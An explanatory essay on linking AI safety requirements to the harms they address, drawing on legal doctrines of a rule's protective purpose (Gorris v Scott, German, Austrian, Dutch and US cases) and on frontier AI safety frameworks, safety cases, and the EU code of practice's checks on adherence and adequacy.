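# Linking each AI safety requirement to the harm it is meant to prevent

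## Rules, the harms behind them, and why the connection matters

A safety requirement states what a developer must do, or what a system must or must not do, for the sake of safety. Each requirement should prevent some harm (injury, damage or loss to people, property or society) or make it less likely. That connection is easy to lose. People can break a rule without increasing the danger that prompted it, and they can suffer a loss that no rule addresses. Lawyers faced this problem long before artificial intelligence (AI) had safety rules, and their standard example is an 1874 English case about a cargo of sheep.

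### Gorris v Scott

In *Gorris v Scott*, a shipowner had contracted to carry sheep from a foreign port to England. According to LawTeacher's *Gorris v Scott* (2018), a case summary for students, a government order required sheep from foreign ports to travel in pens of a specified size and flooring type. The shipowner fitted no pens. The sea washed some of the sheep overboard, and their owner sued for the loss, arguing that the shipowner had neglected the order.

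The sheep were gone, the shipowner had ignored the order, and the court took it as true that ignoring the order had led to the loss. The owner's claim under the order still failed, because the order was not meant to prevent drowning. In the extract from the judgment reproduced by ICLR, the publisher of the Law Reports, Chief Baron Kelly said Parliament had acted "merely for sanitary purposes", to stop infected animals from passing disease to others. The statute's wording supports him. The preamble to the UK Parliament's *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869* gave the Privy Council, which issued the order, power to keep contagious diseases out of Great Britain and to check their spread. It does not mention storms or safe carriage. The Act went on to name the diseases, including cattle plague, foot-and-mouth disease and sheep-pox.

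Pens would still have saved the sheep, but only as a by-product. *Exploring the Interface Between the Common Law of Tort and Statute Law* (Sales, 2023), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice, gives a later example of the same distinction. Parliament had passed a statute to regulate racetracks. Some bookmakers stood to gain from it, but that incidental gain did not entitle them to damages when a track broke the rules.

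The point came up again in 2004, in a case about steel toe-capped boots that an employer had issued to an employee. One boot had a very small hole, icy water got in, and the employee suffered mild frostbite. According to the Law Gazette's *Personal Protective Equipment Regulations 1992*, the Court of Appeal limited the employer's duty to the risk for which the employer had judged the boots necessary, which was heavy objects falling on toes. The House of Lords also found for the employer because the hole did not affect the boots' protection against impact, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defect not related to protection* reports. One of the Court of Appeal judges had dissented, which suggests that people can disagree about the purpose of even a short rule about boots.

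### The basic terms

The sheep case supplies an example of each term that the rest of the subject depends on.

| Term | Meaning | In *Gorris v Scott* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, damage or loss to people, property or society | Livestock falling ill and dying |
| Hazard | A state or event that can lead to harm | An infected animal standing among healthy ones |
| Requirement | A statement of what someone must do, or what a system must do or not do, for the sake of safety | The order that sheep travel in pens |
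| Safeguard | A measure that carries out a requirement | The pens |
| Protective purpose | The persons, interests and dangers that a rule exists to protect or guard against | Protecting British livestock from contagious disease |
| Link | A recorded, reasoned claim that meeting a given requirement prevents or reduces a given hazard | Pens keep sick animals away from healthy ones |
| Violation | A failure to do what a requirement says, whether or not harm follows | Sailing without pens |
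| Gap | A hazard that no requirement covers, or that the existing requirements do not cover well enough | Loose sheep on a deck that waves can sweep |

A hazard exists before anyone is hurt, and it may never cause harm. AI developers mostly use "threat model" for roughly the same idea, a specific way a model could cause harm. A violation doesn't depend on the outcome either, so the shipowner would have broken the disease order even if the sheep had been healthy and the sea calm. Whether there is a gap depends on which rules one counts. The disease order did not cover drowning, but the contract of carriage might have, so someone looking for gaps would need to read both.

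The link is the item most likely to be lost, because a rule can stay in force long after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Suppose the order about pens had survived and the preamble had not. An inspector who read the requirements for the pens' size and flooring could reasonably assume they were meant to keep animals on their feet in rough weather. The inspector might then approve a new design with open rails, which would hold the sheep in place better but let them breathe on one another, and disease would spread through the ship.

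### Frontier models, safety frameworks and safety cases

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, so it might cause harm in many ways, some of them unknown.

A law that applies only to frontier models has to define which models count. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's AI Act currently imposes extra duties for "systemic risk" on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The independent experts who drafted the code of practice for those duties were uneasy about this threshold. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they noted that the Act's idea of systemic risk concerns abilities at or beyond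 those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties, but some estimates had hundreds of models passing the threshold within a few years. The threshold would then still be in force but would no longer distinguish the models that lawmakers had been worried about from the rest.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is part of a series on these frameworks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Earlier reports in the series covered the main parts of a framework: setting thresholds for extreme risks, testing what a model can do, and putting mitigations in place. Many frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of ability, known as a capability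 threshold. For instance, a company might decide that a model able to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon needs a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, and tighter security against theft.

In Europe these policies now have some legal weight. The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it is complying with the law (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A company that signs must set an acceptable level of risk in advance and keep its models below it.

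A safety case is narrower than a framework. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The top claim might be that a chatbot, offered only through the company's own website, gives novices no real help in making a nerve agent. Smaller claims would support it, perhaps that the model refuses such requests and that a filter catches most of those the model fails to refuse, and test results would support those claims. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language for safety cases. A safety case makes the links between safeguards and hazards easier to check, because each safeguard has to appear in the argument as a reason for believing something about a hazard.

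### Adherence and adequacy

Someone who audits a safety framework can ask whether the company followed it (adherence) and whether following it would have kept risk at an acceptable level (adequacy). Either can fail without the other, as the examples of two hypothetical companies show.

The first company's framework requires staff to test every new model for help with chemical weapons before release. The tests would catch a dangerous model, but with a launch date approaching, the company releases a model without running them. The company has failed to follow the rule, and the rule itself doesn't need to be rewritten.

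The second company runs every test in its framework on time and keeps careful records. However, the framework has no test of whether a model can break into computer networks, and the new model can. This is a failure of adequacy, and an auditor who checked the company against the framework line by line would find no violations.

Adherence is usually easier to check than adequacy, because an auditor can take the checklist from the framework and find most of the answers in the company's records. To judge adequacy, the auditor has to know about hazards that may not appear in the framework. If outsiders check only adherence, a company has an incentive to promise less, because a less demanding framework is easier to follow.

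Under the European Commission's code, a company that signs must separately assess the adequacy of its framework and its own adherence to it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. For adequacy, it considers whether its processes and measures are appropriate to the risks from its models, both as people use them now and as it expects people to use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it records each departure from the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons, and plans how to fix whatever could cause further departures.

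The company must also carry out an assessment early if it has reasonable grounds to think that either adequacy or adherence has declined or soon will. The code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss that points to unacceptable risk, and a safeguard that has become much less effective. All of these can happen at a company that has kept every promise, because adequacy can decline when the model or the people attacking it improve.

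Outside auditors face the same division. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices. That scope is wide enough to cover both "we followed our framework" and "our framework keeps the risk low", since an outsider could test either claim. But the two claims need different evidence, and confirming the first is no reason to believe the second. Readers of an audit report need to know which one the auditor examined.

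### Looking back from a loss, looking forward from a hazard

Courts and safety engineers both tie rules to harms, but they do it for different ends and start from opposite sides.

A court starts with a loss that has already happened and works back to the rule to decide who should bear the loss. In England, courts still follow the reasoning of *Gorris v Scott* (1874) when they do this. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case about negligent advice from accountants, Lord Hodge and Lord Sales quoted an earlier judgment that relied on *Gorris v Scott* and put the test for professional advisers in similar terms. The court asks what risk the duty was supposed to guard against, and the claimant has to prove that the loss resulted from that risk. If the claim succeeds, the compensation aims to put the claimant, so far as money can, where they would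 have been without the negligence. German law has its own test of a rule's protective purpose, and courts elsewhere have added refinements.

Engineers write safety requirements before anything has gone wrong. Someone designing a railway level crossing writes down a hazard, such as a train arriving while the barrier is up, works out what could cause it, and writes requirements that remove those causes or make them rare. The engineer wants to know whether the requirements together leave a risk that people can accept, not how to compensate anyone for harm.

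A court never hears about a violation that hurt nobody, however reckless it was, because nobody has a loss to claim for. An engineer can identify that violation as a missing safeguard against a known hazard, but has no requirement for a hazard that nobody listed. Working from hazards to requirements, as the engineer does, seems more important for frontier AI, because money would do little to repair the harms that developers' frameworks address. The court's question is still useful after an incident, when people have to decide whether a broken rule had anything to do with what happened.

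The two aims also affect each other, because the prospect of paying compensation influences what people do beforehand. In *Expanding Liability for Negligence Per Se*, Porat (2009) gives the example of a statute that requires employers with five or more disabled employees to put railings on their stairs. Railings cost 80 and reduce the expected harm to disabled employees by 60 and to everyone else by 30, so they are worth installing only if both groups are counted. If the courts hold that the statute protects only disabled employees, an employer who thinks only of money will not install railings, because the expected compensation of 60 is less than the 80 they cost. Yet Porat points out that the statute's main goal was surely to get railings built.

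The result depends on the numbers. If railings reduced the harm to disabled employees by 100, the employer would install them anyway, and as Porat concedes, courts rarely know the real figures. But the example matters for anyone who records which hazards each requirement addresses, because a safeguard may be justified only by its combined effect on several hazards. If the record names just one of them, and that one later fades, the next reviewer will see no reason for the safeguard and may well remove it.

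## Deciding whether a harm falls within a rule's purpose

In *Gorris v Scott*, the statute's preamble mentioned only disease. Few cases are that easy, and German courts have developed a more orderly test. It begins with section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, which provides two routes to compensation. Subsection (1) makes a person pay for intentionally or negligently injuring someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or other rights. That list does not include purely financial loss. Subsection (2) makes a person pay for breaching a statute whose purpose is to protect others. It lists no protected interests, so what a claimant can recover depends on the statute the defendant broke.

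### The four questions

A court that applies subsection (2) has to answer yes to four questions before it awards compensation:

1. Does the rule protect individuals at all, and not just the public in general?
2. Is the claimant one of the people it protects?
3. Does it protect the interest that suffered, such as health, property or money?
4. Did the loss arise from the kind of danger the rule addresses?

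Law students learn the questions about individuals, claimants and interests from outlines such as Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Schadensersatz wegen Schutzgesetzverletzung, §823 II BGB*. Protecting individuals can be secondary to a public aim, as long as it is one of the rule's purposes. Occasionally the legislature settles this point itself. When the German parliament required large companies to watch for abuses in their supply chains, it specified that a breach could not be the basis of civil liability and gave enforcement to a federal office instead.

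The question about the danger often decides the case, as in *Deliktsrechtlicher Schadensersatzanspruch des Kapitalanlegers aufgrund der fehlenden Gewerbeerlaubnis des Kapitalanlagenvermittlers* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). In 2007 an investor put €10,000, plus a €500 fee, into a patent fund on the advice of a consultant who worked for a brokerage firm. The consultant had a trade licence but the firm did not. The claimant argued that nobody had explained certain risks of the fund, and that the firm was liable because it had no licence.

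The court assumed in the claimant's favour that the firm needed a licence and that the licensing rule protected individual investors, but it still rejected the claim. Before granting a licence, the authority checked whether applicants' finances were in order and whether they were reliable, which mainly meant having no recent convictions for offences such as fraud. It did not check their knowledge of investments. Lawmakers had discussed requiring such knowledge but dropped the idea, partly because most of the known abuses had other causes. The licence therefore protected investors against dishonest or bankrupt brokers, but this investor's complaint was about poor information. The court contrasted this licence with the German banking licence, which involves additional checks on expertise and capital and gives customers wider protection.

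A rule's purpose includes both the interest it protects and the danger it protects that interest from. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law* summarises a 1989 case in which a man with high blood pressure collided with a car whose driver had ignored the right of way. The people in the other car then accused him of causing the crash, and he had a stroke. The court accepted that a defendant has to take a victim's poor health as it is, but held that the right-of-way rule was not meant to prevent strokes brought on by a quarrel. If the rule's purpose were recorded only as "protecting health", the danger would be missing and the rule might seem to cover every way of falling ill.

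### The motorcyclist's legal costs

The Bundesgerichtshof had already taken this approach well beyond statutes in *BGHZ 27, 137*, decided on 22 April 1958. A motorcyclist was riding along a village's main road when an oncoming car turned left across his path into a side street. The collision injured him and damaged both vehicles. Prosecutors charged both drivers. A court convicted the car driver of negligently causing bodily harm, but he died of an unrelated cause before anyone could serve the order on him. The motorcyclist received a DM 30 penalty for speeding, but a higher court quashed it, and he was acquitted at the rehearing for lack of evidence.

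He then sued the driver's widow, as heir, for what he had spent on his defence. The first court allowed four-fifths of the claim. The appeal court rejected it because it saw no causal connection between the bad driving and the legal costs.

The Bundesgerichtshof agreed with the result but declined to decide whether there was a causal connection. German courts had usually limited liability through the doctrine of adequate causation, which makes a defendant liable for consequences that such conduct generally makes more likely, but not for those that come about only through a freak chain of events. The doctrine works well enough for freak accidents but is much less useful for a lawyer's bill after a crash that injured someone, because a criminal investigation is a fairly ordinary result of such a crash. Even when a loss was likely, someone still has to decide who should bear it. The court said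 the doctrine was "not always capable of providing a proper solution", and noted that it had reached the same view in earlier cases.

The court turned instead to the legal scholar Ernst von Caemmerer, who had focused on whether the loss lay within the area that the broken rule protects. Judges already asked this under subsection (2), following the Reichsgericht, the court's predecessor. In 1958 the Bundesgerichtshof held that the same limit applies under subsection (1), because that provision also has a purpose, which is to protect people against the risks that arise from an injury to their body, health or property. Otherwise, a claimant who failed under a traffic rule could have avoided the limit by claiming the same money under subsection (1), since a road accident that injures someone usually gives rise to a claim there too.

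The judges then considered which of the motorcyclist's possible losses fell within the purpose of subsection (1). Medical treatment and repairs clearly did. So did lost earnings and the lost use of a vehicle in the owner's business, which are financial losses like the defence costs but result from the injury or the damage to the vehicle. The defence costs, however, arose because the authorities suspected the motorcyclist of an offence and decided to prosecute. The same thing can happen to a driver who walks away unhurt, or to one whose driving causes no accident. The court called prosecution a general risk that affects every citizen.

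The claim under subsection (2) also failed, because the traffic regulation the motorcyclist relied on protected the orderly movement of traffic and the health and property of road users, but not their financial interests.

Under subsection (1), the breach must cause the loss through an injury to one of the listed interests, and the prosecution did not result from the motorcyclist's injuries. The court therefore considered it irrelevant that there would have been no prosecution without the collision, even if the causal connection is as strong as the old doctrine required.

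### Late filing for insolvency

Later in 1958 the same panel of judges had to decide how far a rule protects people who have lost only money. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGHZ 29, 100* (1958), the rule required the directors of a private company to start bankruptcy proceedings as soon as the company became insolvent or its balance sheet showed more debts than assets. A supplier had sold raw materials to one such company for years. When proceedings began on 17 July 1954, the supplier claimed DM 26,604, but the assets did not cover even the claims ranked ahead of it. The appeal court found that the directors should have filed by January. The supplier sued one of them for the full price of the goods it had delivered since then.

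The director first argued that the filing duty gave creditors no claim of their own. Another part of the statute already made directors reimburse the company for improper payments, which the director considered the only remedy. The court disagreed because late filing always hurts creditors, who need the protection all the more since the shareholders of a private company are not personally liable for its debts.

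The court also rejected the director's argument that the duty protected only those who were already creditors when it arose. The duty continues for as long as the company remains insolvent, so it protects a supplier who extends credit during that time.

The director mostly won, however, on the question of danger. The court saw the main purpose of prompt filing as preserving the company's remaining assets so that creditors would get as much as possible from them. The supplier's complaint was that it had given credit to a company that should already have been in bankruptcy. Prompt filing would have prevented that too, but the court held that "not the effect of the law but its substance and aim" counted. It found no sign that lawmakers had meant to protect people against trusting an insolvent company. Someone who misjudges a customer's finances normally has to prove fraud or similar misconduct.

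The difference in money can be large. Suppose a supplier delivers goods worth DM 10,000 in March, when bankruptcy would have paid ordinary creditors 30 per cent of their claims. By July it pays only 5 per cent, so the delay has reduced the supplier's payment from DM 3,000 to DM 500. On the court's reading, the director owes the supplier the DM 2,500 lost through the delay, and the supplier bears the other DM 7,000 of its loss.

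This reading lasted until 1994, when the Bundesgerichtshof abandoned its 1958 position and allowed new creditors to recover the whole loss they suffer by dealing with an insolvent company. The ruling appears in HVBG's *Haftung eines GmbH-Geschäftsführers bei nicht rechtzeitiger Konkursanmeldung* (1994), a bulletin from the federation of German accident insurers. Bitter's lecture slides, *Insolvenzverschleppungshaftung* (2012), describe the change as redefining what the duty protects. Old creditors still receive only the reduction in their share, while new creditors are put back where they would have been had they never dealt with the company. This generally leaves out their profit on the sale, so if the goods in the example had cost the supplier DM 8,000, the claim would start from that figure.

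The directors still had to file promptly, but the court had changed its view of the reason for this duty, and a new creditor could now recover several times the old award. If someone had written down the duty's purpose in 1960 and never checked it again, their record would have been wrong by 1995.

The duty has since moved to the Insolvency Code, and the courts have kept to the wider reading. In OLG München's *Ausgeschiedener GmbH-Geschäftsführer* (2023), the Munich Court of Appeal held that the duty protects new creditors who did not know of the insolvency. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the Bundesgerichtshof decided in July 2024 that a former director can be liable even to people who contracted with the company after the director had left, provided the danger created by the failure to file still existed when they suffered the loss. OLG München's *Haftung eines ausgeschiedenen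 Geschäftsführers für Insolvenzverschleppungsschäden von Neugläubigern* (2024) adds that the necessary connection between that danger and the loss will normally be present.

The sums can now be substantial. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *II ZR 165/23* (2025), an investor had paid €298,799 for shipping containers and received €66,177.74 in rent before the sellers' group collapsed as a Ponzi scheme. The court sent the case back for a new hearing but upheld, in principle, liability for late filing on the six contracts the investor had signed while the director was in office. Under the 1958 reading, the investor could have claimed only the fall in the creditors' share.

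### The unlicensed bus service

A rule can also protect money directly, as in the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGHZ 26, 42* (1957). A bus operator was licensed to run two buses for private hire and excursions, but the licence expressly prohibited regular services between fixed places. The German Federal Railways alleged that the operator was running such a service and that most of its passengers would otherwise have gone by train. The railways asked for an account of the journeys and passengers, and for part of the fares they had lost.

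Nobody had been hurt and no property had been damaged, so subsection (1) would have been of little help to the Railways under the reasoning in the motorcyclist's case. The Railways won under subsection (2) because the Act on passenger transport gave them a special position. They did not need a licence themselves. The authorities had to hear them before licensing a new cross-country route, and the Railways could go to court if their objections failed. The authorities also had to refuse a licence for a regular service that would compete unfairly with an existing operator. Their control of fares protected the Railways against ruinous undercutting.

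These provisions answer all four questions. The Act served a public aim, an efficient transport system, but it also protected individual operators. The Railways were prominent among them. The protected interest was their revenue, and the danger was that unlicensed services would take their passengers, which the Railways said had happened.

The bus operator objected that a law of this kind violated the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation. The court replied that the Railways, unlike private firms, could not drop unprofitable routes or set fares as they liked, and had costly obligations to present and former staff. If private operators took all the profitable routes, the Railways could not keep running the others. The public interest and the Railways' private interest therefore largely coincided, so a court did not have to choose between them.

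The judgment cites similar cases in which dairies won against an unlicensed competitor and pharmacists won against shops that sold medicines unlawfully. The protection has limits, though. If a shopkeeper lost customers because the new bus took them to a larger town, the illegal service would have caused that financial loss too. But nothing in the provisions the court relied on was about stopping residents from shopping elsewhere.

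### Austria and the Netherlands

Austrian courts reach a similar result under section 1311 of their Civil Code, which makes people liable when they break a law designed to prevent accidental harm. The Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, has applied the idea to claims against public authorities in a long line of decisions going back at least to OGH (1955). Its clearest statement, from 1993, is that a defendant is liable only for losses that arise from the very danger that led the legislature to require or prohibit the conduct. The court said that without such a limit, the state's liability would be unbounded.

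Two later rulings refined the formula. In 1998 the court held that a person who merely benefits from an official's compliance with a public duty has no claim when the official neglects it. In 2006 it held that preventing the loss need only be one of the rule's purposes. It can be hard to tell a secondary purpose from a by-product. In a 2000 case, the court said that planning law exists to organise the use of land, not to protect existing businesses from unwelcome competition. Together with the German bus case, this ruling shows that protection from competitors can be the purpose of one permit system and a side effect of another. In 2007 the OGH also warned that a court must do more than paraphrase the statute, since not every protection a rule provides is part of its purpose.

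In Austria, OGH (1987) interpreted the criminal provision on late insolvency filing as a ban on taking on new debts once a company cannot pay. New creditors could therefore recover everything they lost by relying on the company, minus their profit margin. The German court abandoned its earlier view and adopted the same one seven years later.

Dutch law calls this condition relativity. Under article 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, a person who breaks a rule owes no compensation if the rule does not serve to protect against the damage as the injured person suffered it. *The Relativity of Statutory Provisions* (Den Hollander, 2016) describes a ship that sank and caused damage after public authorities had wrongly certified it and admitted it to traffic. The Dutch Supreme Court held that this damage lay outside the purpose of the certification rules, so the authorities did not have to pay. Many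 people would have expected the opposite ruling, since ship certification seems meant to prevent sinking.

In another Dutch case, a crumbling pillar harmed one of its co-owners, and the court held that a rule on owners' liability protected that person too. Den Hollander explains that the legislature seldom says whom or what a provision protects, so judges usually have to decide for themselves. Critics accuse the court of quietly making political choices in such cases. Others reply that the concept is meant to limit liability.

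The commentary on the English translation of the Bundesgerichtshof insolvency decision argues more bluntly that the search for a purpose does little to hide the court's own value judgments. Judges tend to read a statute generously when life is at stake and less so when the loss is only property, like the sheep in *Gorris v Scott*. The commentary also questions why a statute should have just one purpose, and suggests that a judge who looks for a single one may find it easier to limit liability. The Austrian ruling of 2006 partly addresses this by letting a claimant rely on a secondary purpose, but judges still have discretion over what counts as one.

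### Negligence per se in the United States

An American claimant who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, the breach of a safety statute can establish this by itself. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, states the rule in section 14 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts. The breach must be unexcused, the statute must be designed to protect against the type of accident that the defendant's conduct caused, and the victim must belong to the class of people the statute protects. The last two conditions address most of the same issues as the four German questions.

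It can be hard to tell whom a rule is meant to protect. Porat cites two decisions of the Georgia Court of Appeals about speed limits near schools. In 1950 the court held that the limit did not protect a thirty-five-year-old woman hurt in a crash, because it was there for children and others on their way to or from school. In the second case, three years later, a driver speeding through a school zone hit a trolley and injured a passenger, and the court said the limit protected everyone who used the road in that zone.

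Courts have also disagreed about how far workplace rules extend. A woman fell on department store stairs in California that lacked the centre handrail required by an industrial safety order. The store argued that the order protected only employees, but the court held in 1957 that it protected the public too. By contrast, the Restatement's commentary suggests that a statute like the one in Porat's railings example may not protect an able-bodied person.

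A claimant who fails the two conditions can still try to prove ordinary negligence, which limits how much the conditions matter. In a 1997 Georgia case, someone fell because of a badly designed wheelchair ramp. The claimant could not rely on the disability statute, being neither disabled nor elderly, but the court held the developer liable under the general law of negligence.

Porat thinks courts give the conditions far too much weight. If breaking a statute foreseeably increased the risk to someone, that person should presumably be able to recover, even if lawmakers were mainly thinking of other people. The exception is for precautions an employer takes separately for each person, such as helmets, rather than shared ones such as railings. If a statute requires helmets only for employees, letting visitors sue because they weren't given one doesn't help the employees.

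Porat would start from the effects that people could expect a rule to have, which the German court refused to do in 1958. The court's caution is reasonable for compensation, since almost any rule benefits somebody by accident, and Porat accepts that lawmakers may want to limit what a defendant owes. An engineer's record of a safeguard can be less strict, listing every hazard that the safeguard reduces and marking the one that prompted the rule.

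### A breach outside the purpose is still a breach

All of these tests determine who receives compensation, not whether the defendant broke the rule. In the cases Porat discusses, there was generally no doubt that someone had violated the statute, and the only dispute was whether the victim could recover. In 1973, for instance, a Montana court rejected the claim of a motorcyclist who swerved to avoid one car and hit another parked beside a fire hydrant, because the ordinance against parking there existed to give firefighters access. (Porat would have rejected the claim for a different reason, that parking by a hydrant makes such a collision no more likely than parking elsewhere.) The car was still parked illegally, and the ruling would not have stopped the city from fining its driver.

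The German statutes carried penalties of their own. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, a director who failed to file in time could be imprisoned or fined. That penalty did not depend on how much a particular supplier could recover. The Act likewise made the bus operator punishable for running a regular service without a licence. If the buses had run empty, they would have taken no passengers from the Railways and the operator would have owed the Railways nothing, but the authorities could still have punished the operator for every journey.

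## Working out a purpose that the rule does not state

To answer any of the four German questions, a court must know what the rule is for. When lawmakers have not said, judges look for clues in the wording, the drafting papers, the wider scheme and, less often, the penalty for a breach.

### The clues and how they mislead

Judges usually start with a rule's wording, but the wording often doesn't settle the dispute. A European directive required authorities to assess the effects of large construction projects on several things, including "material assets". A house is clearly a material asset, but in *Jutta Leth v Republik Österreich, Land Niederösterreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice could not tell from those two words whether they also covered the house's price. The court relied on the directive's preamble, which referred to the environment and the quality of life, and held that the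 price was not covered.

Drafting history helps most when the drafters happened to address the point in dispute. Pfizer had registered its hair-growth product Regaine as a medicine, while its competitor Cosmétique sold a similar product, Dercos, as an unregistered cosmetic. Pfizer sued for lost sales. *De relativiteit van wettelijke normen* (den Hollander, 2016) recounts that the Dutch government had explained in the early 1950s that its Medicines Act would lay down rules only where public health required them. In 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect manufacturers against unfair competition.

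Verheij (2020) points out in *Van Duwbank Linda naar Schietincident Alphen aan den Rijn* that legislators who write public-law rules seldom discuss liability. A judge who later gives great weight to one of their phrases may be relying on wording they chose without liability in mind.

The surrounding scheme was a good guide to the rule's purpose in the German bus case, because the Act gave the Railways a right to object to new licences. In other cases, people can read the same provision differently. The Dutch rules on inspecting Rhine ships rest on an 1868 treaty, which also set up special courts to hear claims for damage caused by skippers and raftsmen. That might suggest that the treaty protects people's property. The Advocate General advising the Dutch Supreme Court saw a hint, though not a compelling one, that the state was not supposed to pay, because the treaty mentions skippers but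 not the state. Den Hollander takes the provision to mean only that some court should be available to hear such claims.

The penalty is probably the weakest clue. A fine or a prison sentence suggests that lawmakers cared about public order, yet the German bus operator faced punishment and was still liable to the Railways. The Austrian Supreme Court held in OGH (1981) that a rule can protect individuals even if it is part of public law and does not exist solely for their benefit. Judges have also drawn opposite conclusions from very similar rules. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, notes that American courts treat speed limits as protecting other motorists and pedestrians, whereas an English court held in 1923 that traffic regulations protected the whole public and so gave no individual a claim.

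Since the clues are so unreliable, den Hollander proposes dividing the work between legislators and judges. A court should accept that a rule protects individuals' financial interests only if the text or the drafting history positively indicates this. If so, the court should decide for itself whether that protection covers the claimant's particular loss. The Dutch Supreme Court does not use this model, but ten of the twelve rulings that den Hollander examined fit it reasonably well.

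Under this approach, a claimant loses if the lawmakers did not state the rule's purpose. That is defensible for a court that does not want to invent liabilities. It would be a poor habit for someone reviewing safety requirements, who should try to find out the purpose when it is missing.

### Several purposes, and side effects

Under the Austrian rulings of 1998 and 2006, a claimant can rely on a rule's secondary purpose but not on a side effect of the rule. A 1996 ruling, which the Austrian Supreme Court's database lists under OGH (1971), also requires the rule to have been aimed at a harm like the one that occurred.

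Suppose a regulation requires a factory to fence its waste pond. The drafters want to stop children from drowning and, less urgently, to stop cattle from drinking the water. The fence would also shelter a neighbour's greenhouse from the wind. If the factory never builds the fence and a farmer's cow dies after drinking from the pond, the farmer can rely on the regulation, even though protecting cattle was the less urgent purpose. The neighbour cannot rely on it when a gale wrecks the greenhouse, even if the fence would have prevented the damage and the greenhouse was worth more than the cow.

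The hair-growth case shows that a rule with two purposes doesn't necessarily protect everyone who benefits from it. The European directive behind the Dutch Act was mainly about public health but also aimed to remove barriers to trade in medicines between member states. Pfizer could therefore point to an economic purpose. But opening up trade between countries is different from protecting one manufacturer from another, and the courts treated Pfizer's commercial advantage from the registration rules as a side effect.

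Pfizer still won part of its case on a separate ground. The appeal court found that Cosmétique had gained a head start by avoiding the cost and delay of registration and the restrictions on advertising medicines. It held that, in the circumstances, this broke an unwritten duty of care towards a competitor. The Supreme Court let that part of the ruling stand.

A rule may protect only one of two people harmed by the same decision. In 2003 the OGH held that planning laws protect landowners when an authority changes a zoning plan, but not people who have contracts with those landowners. A tenant who had planned to open a shop on the land might lose as much as the owner and still have no claim under those laws.

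### Duties to inspect, assess or license

A rule's purpose is especially hard to establish when the rule requires someone to check what someone else is responsible for making safe. For example, a building inspector who overlooks a weak foundation did not create the weakness. Duties to evaluate AI models raise a similar difficulty because missing a test does not itself make a model dangerous.

In BGH (1963), a decision of Germany's Bundesgerichtshof, a local authority issued a building permit without properly checking the architect's calculations for the foundations. The building collapsed during construction. The builder and architect were insolvent, so the site owner sued the authority.

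The BGH began with the general position that officials owe their duties to the state and the public. An official duty can also be meant to protect individuals, which judges infer from the provisions behind the duty and the nature of the official's task. Here the task was to guard against unsafe buildings, which threaten life, health and property. The check therefore protected everyone who might be endangered, including residents, visitors, neighbours, passers-by and workmen. It could also protect the owner if the building fell on them or their other belongings. But this owner had lost only the building itself, and the BGH held that the check was not meant to protect an owner's investment in a sound building.

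The Dutch Supreme Court was less generous in Duwbak Linda (2004), the case of the sunken ship. The *Linda* was a barge moored beside a group of dredging vessels in a gravel pit on the Meuse. One night it sank because its bottom plates had rusted through, and it damaged the dredging vessels. Just over a year earlier, experts from a private inspection firm and the state shipping inspectorate had passed the barge, and the state had renewed its certificate. The dredging company sued the barge's owner, the inspection firm and the state.

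The claims against the firm and the state failed. In the reasoning den Hollander quotes, the judges accepted that the inspection rules promoted the safety of shipping, including by preventing accidents caused by unsound ships. But they found nothing in the treaty or the regulations to show that the duty to inspect carefully also protected the individual interests of third parties. The owner remained responsible for the barge, and a certificate did not guarantee that it would stay sound. The court was also concerned that the group of possible claimants was in principle unlimited, and that they might suffer losses in ways that were often impossible to foresee. Because the duty's purpose limited whom it protected, it made no difference that the barge was 32 years old and perhaps needed a closer look.

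Both courts rejected the claims against the public authorities, but they disagreed about whom a safety check protects. By the German court's reasoning, the dredging company was like a neighbour whose property the building had fallen on, so the check would presumably have protected it.

Verheij finds the Dutch reasoning strained, because making shipping safer in general means preventing particular accidents. The concern about unlimited claims seems to come from an American judgment about accountants, whose reports a great many people may rely on. Far fewer people are near a sinking ship, and it is easy to foresee how the ship could cause damage.

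A later Dutch case about a gun licence had the opposite outcome. In 2011 a man killed six people and wounded sixteen at a shopping centre in Alphen aan den Rijn, then killed himself. The police had refused him a licence in 2005 but granted one in 2008 and renewed it twice, without taking account of his psychiatric admission or his involvement in earlier incidents with an air gun.

The district court followed Duwbak Linda and rejected the claims against the police. The appeal court consulted the parliamentary papers on the Firearms Act of 1919 and concluded that lawmakers had wanted to prevent people from becoming victims. It allowed claims for death and injury only. In 2019 the Supreme Court agreed that the rules protected individuals, but inferred this from the licensing scheme. The police may grant a licence only if it is clearly safe to do so, and the rule is this strict because guns are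 dangerous. The court added that the shopkeepers' property damage and lost income could not simply be excluded as a class.

Verheij sees no clear explanation in the judgment for treating guns and barges differently. In both cases, a public body had wrongly assessed something as safe, and the *Linda* hurt nobody purely by chance. The best explanation Verheij can offer is that the state has a monopoly on force, which makes keeping guns out of the wrong hands one of its core tasks. Verheij also suggests that claimants may do better to rely on the general duty of care, because the outcome of a search for a rule's purpose is so hard to predict.

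### The missing environmental assessment

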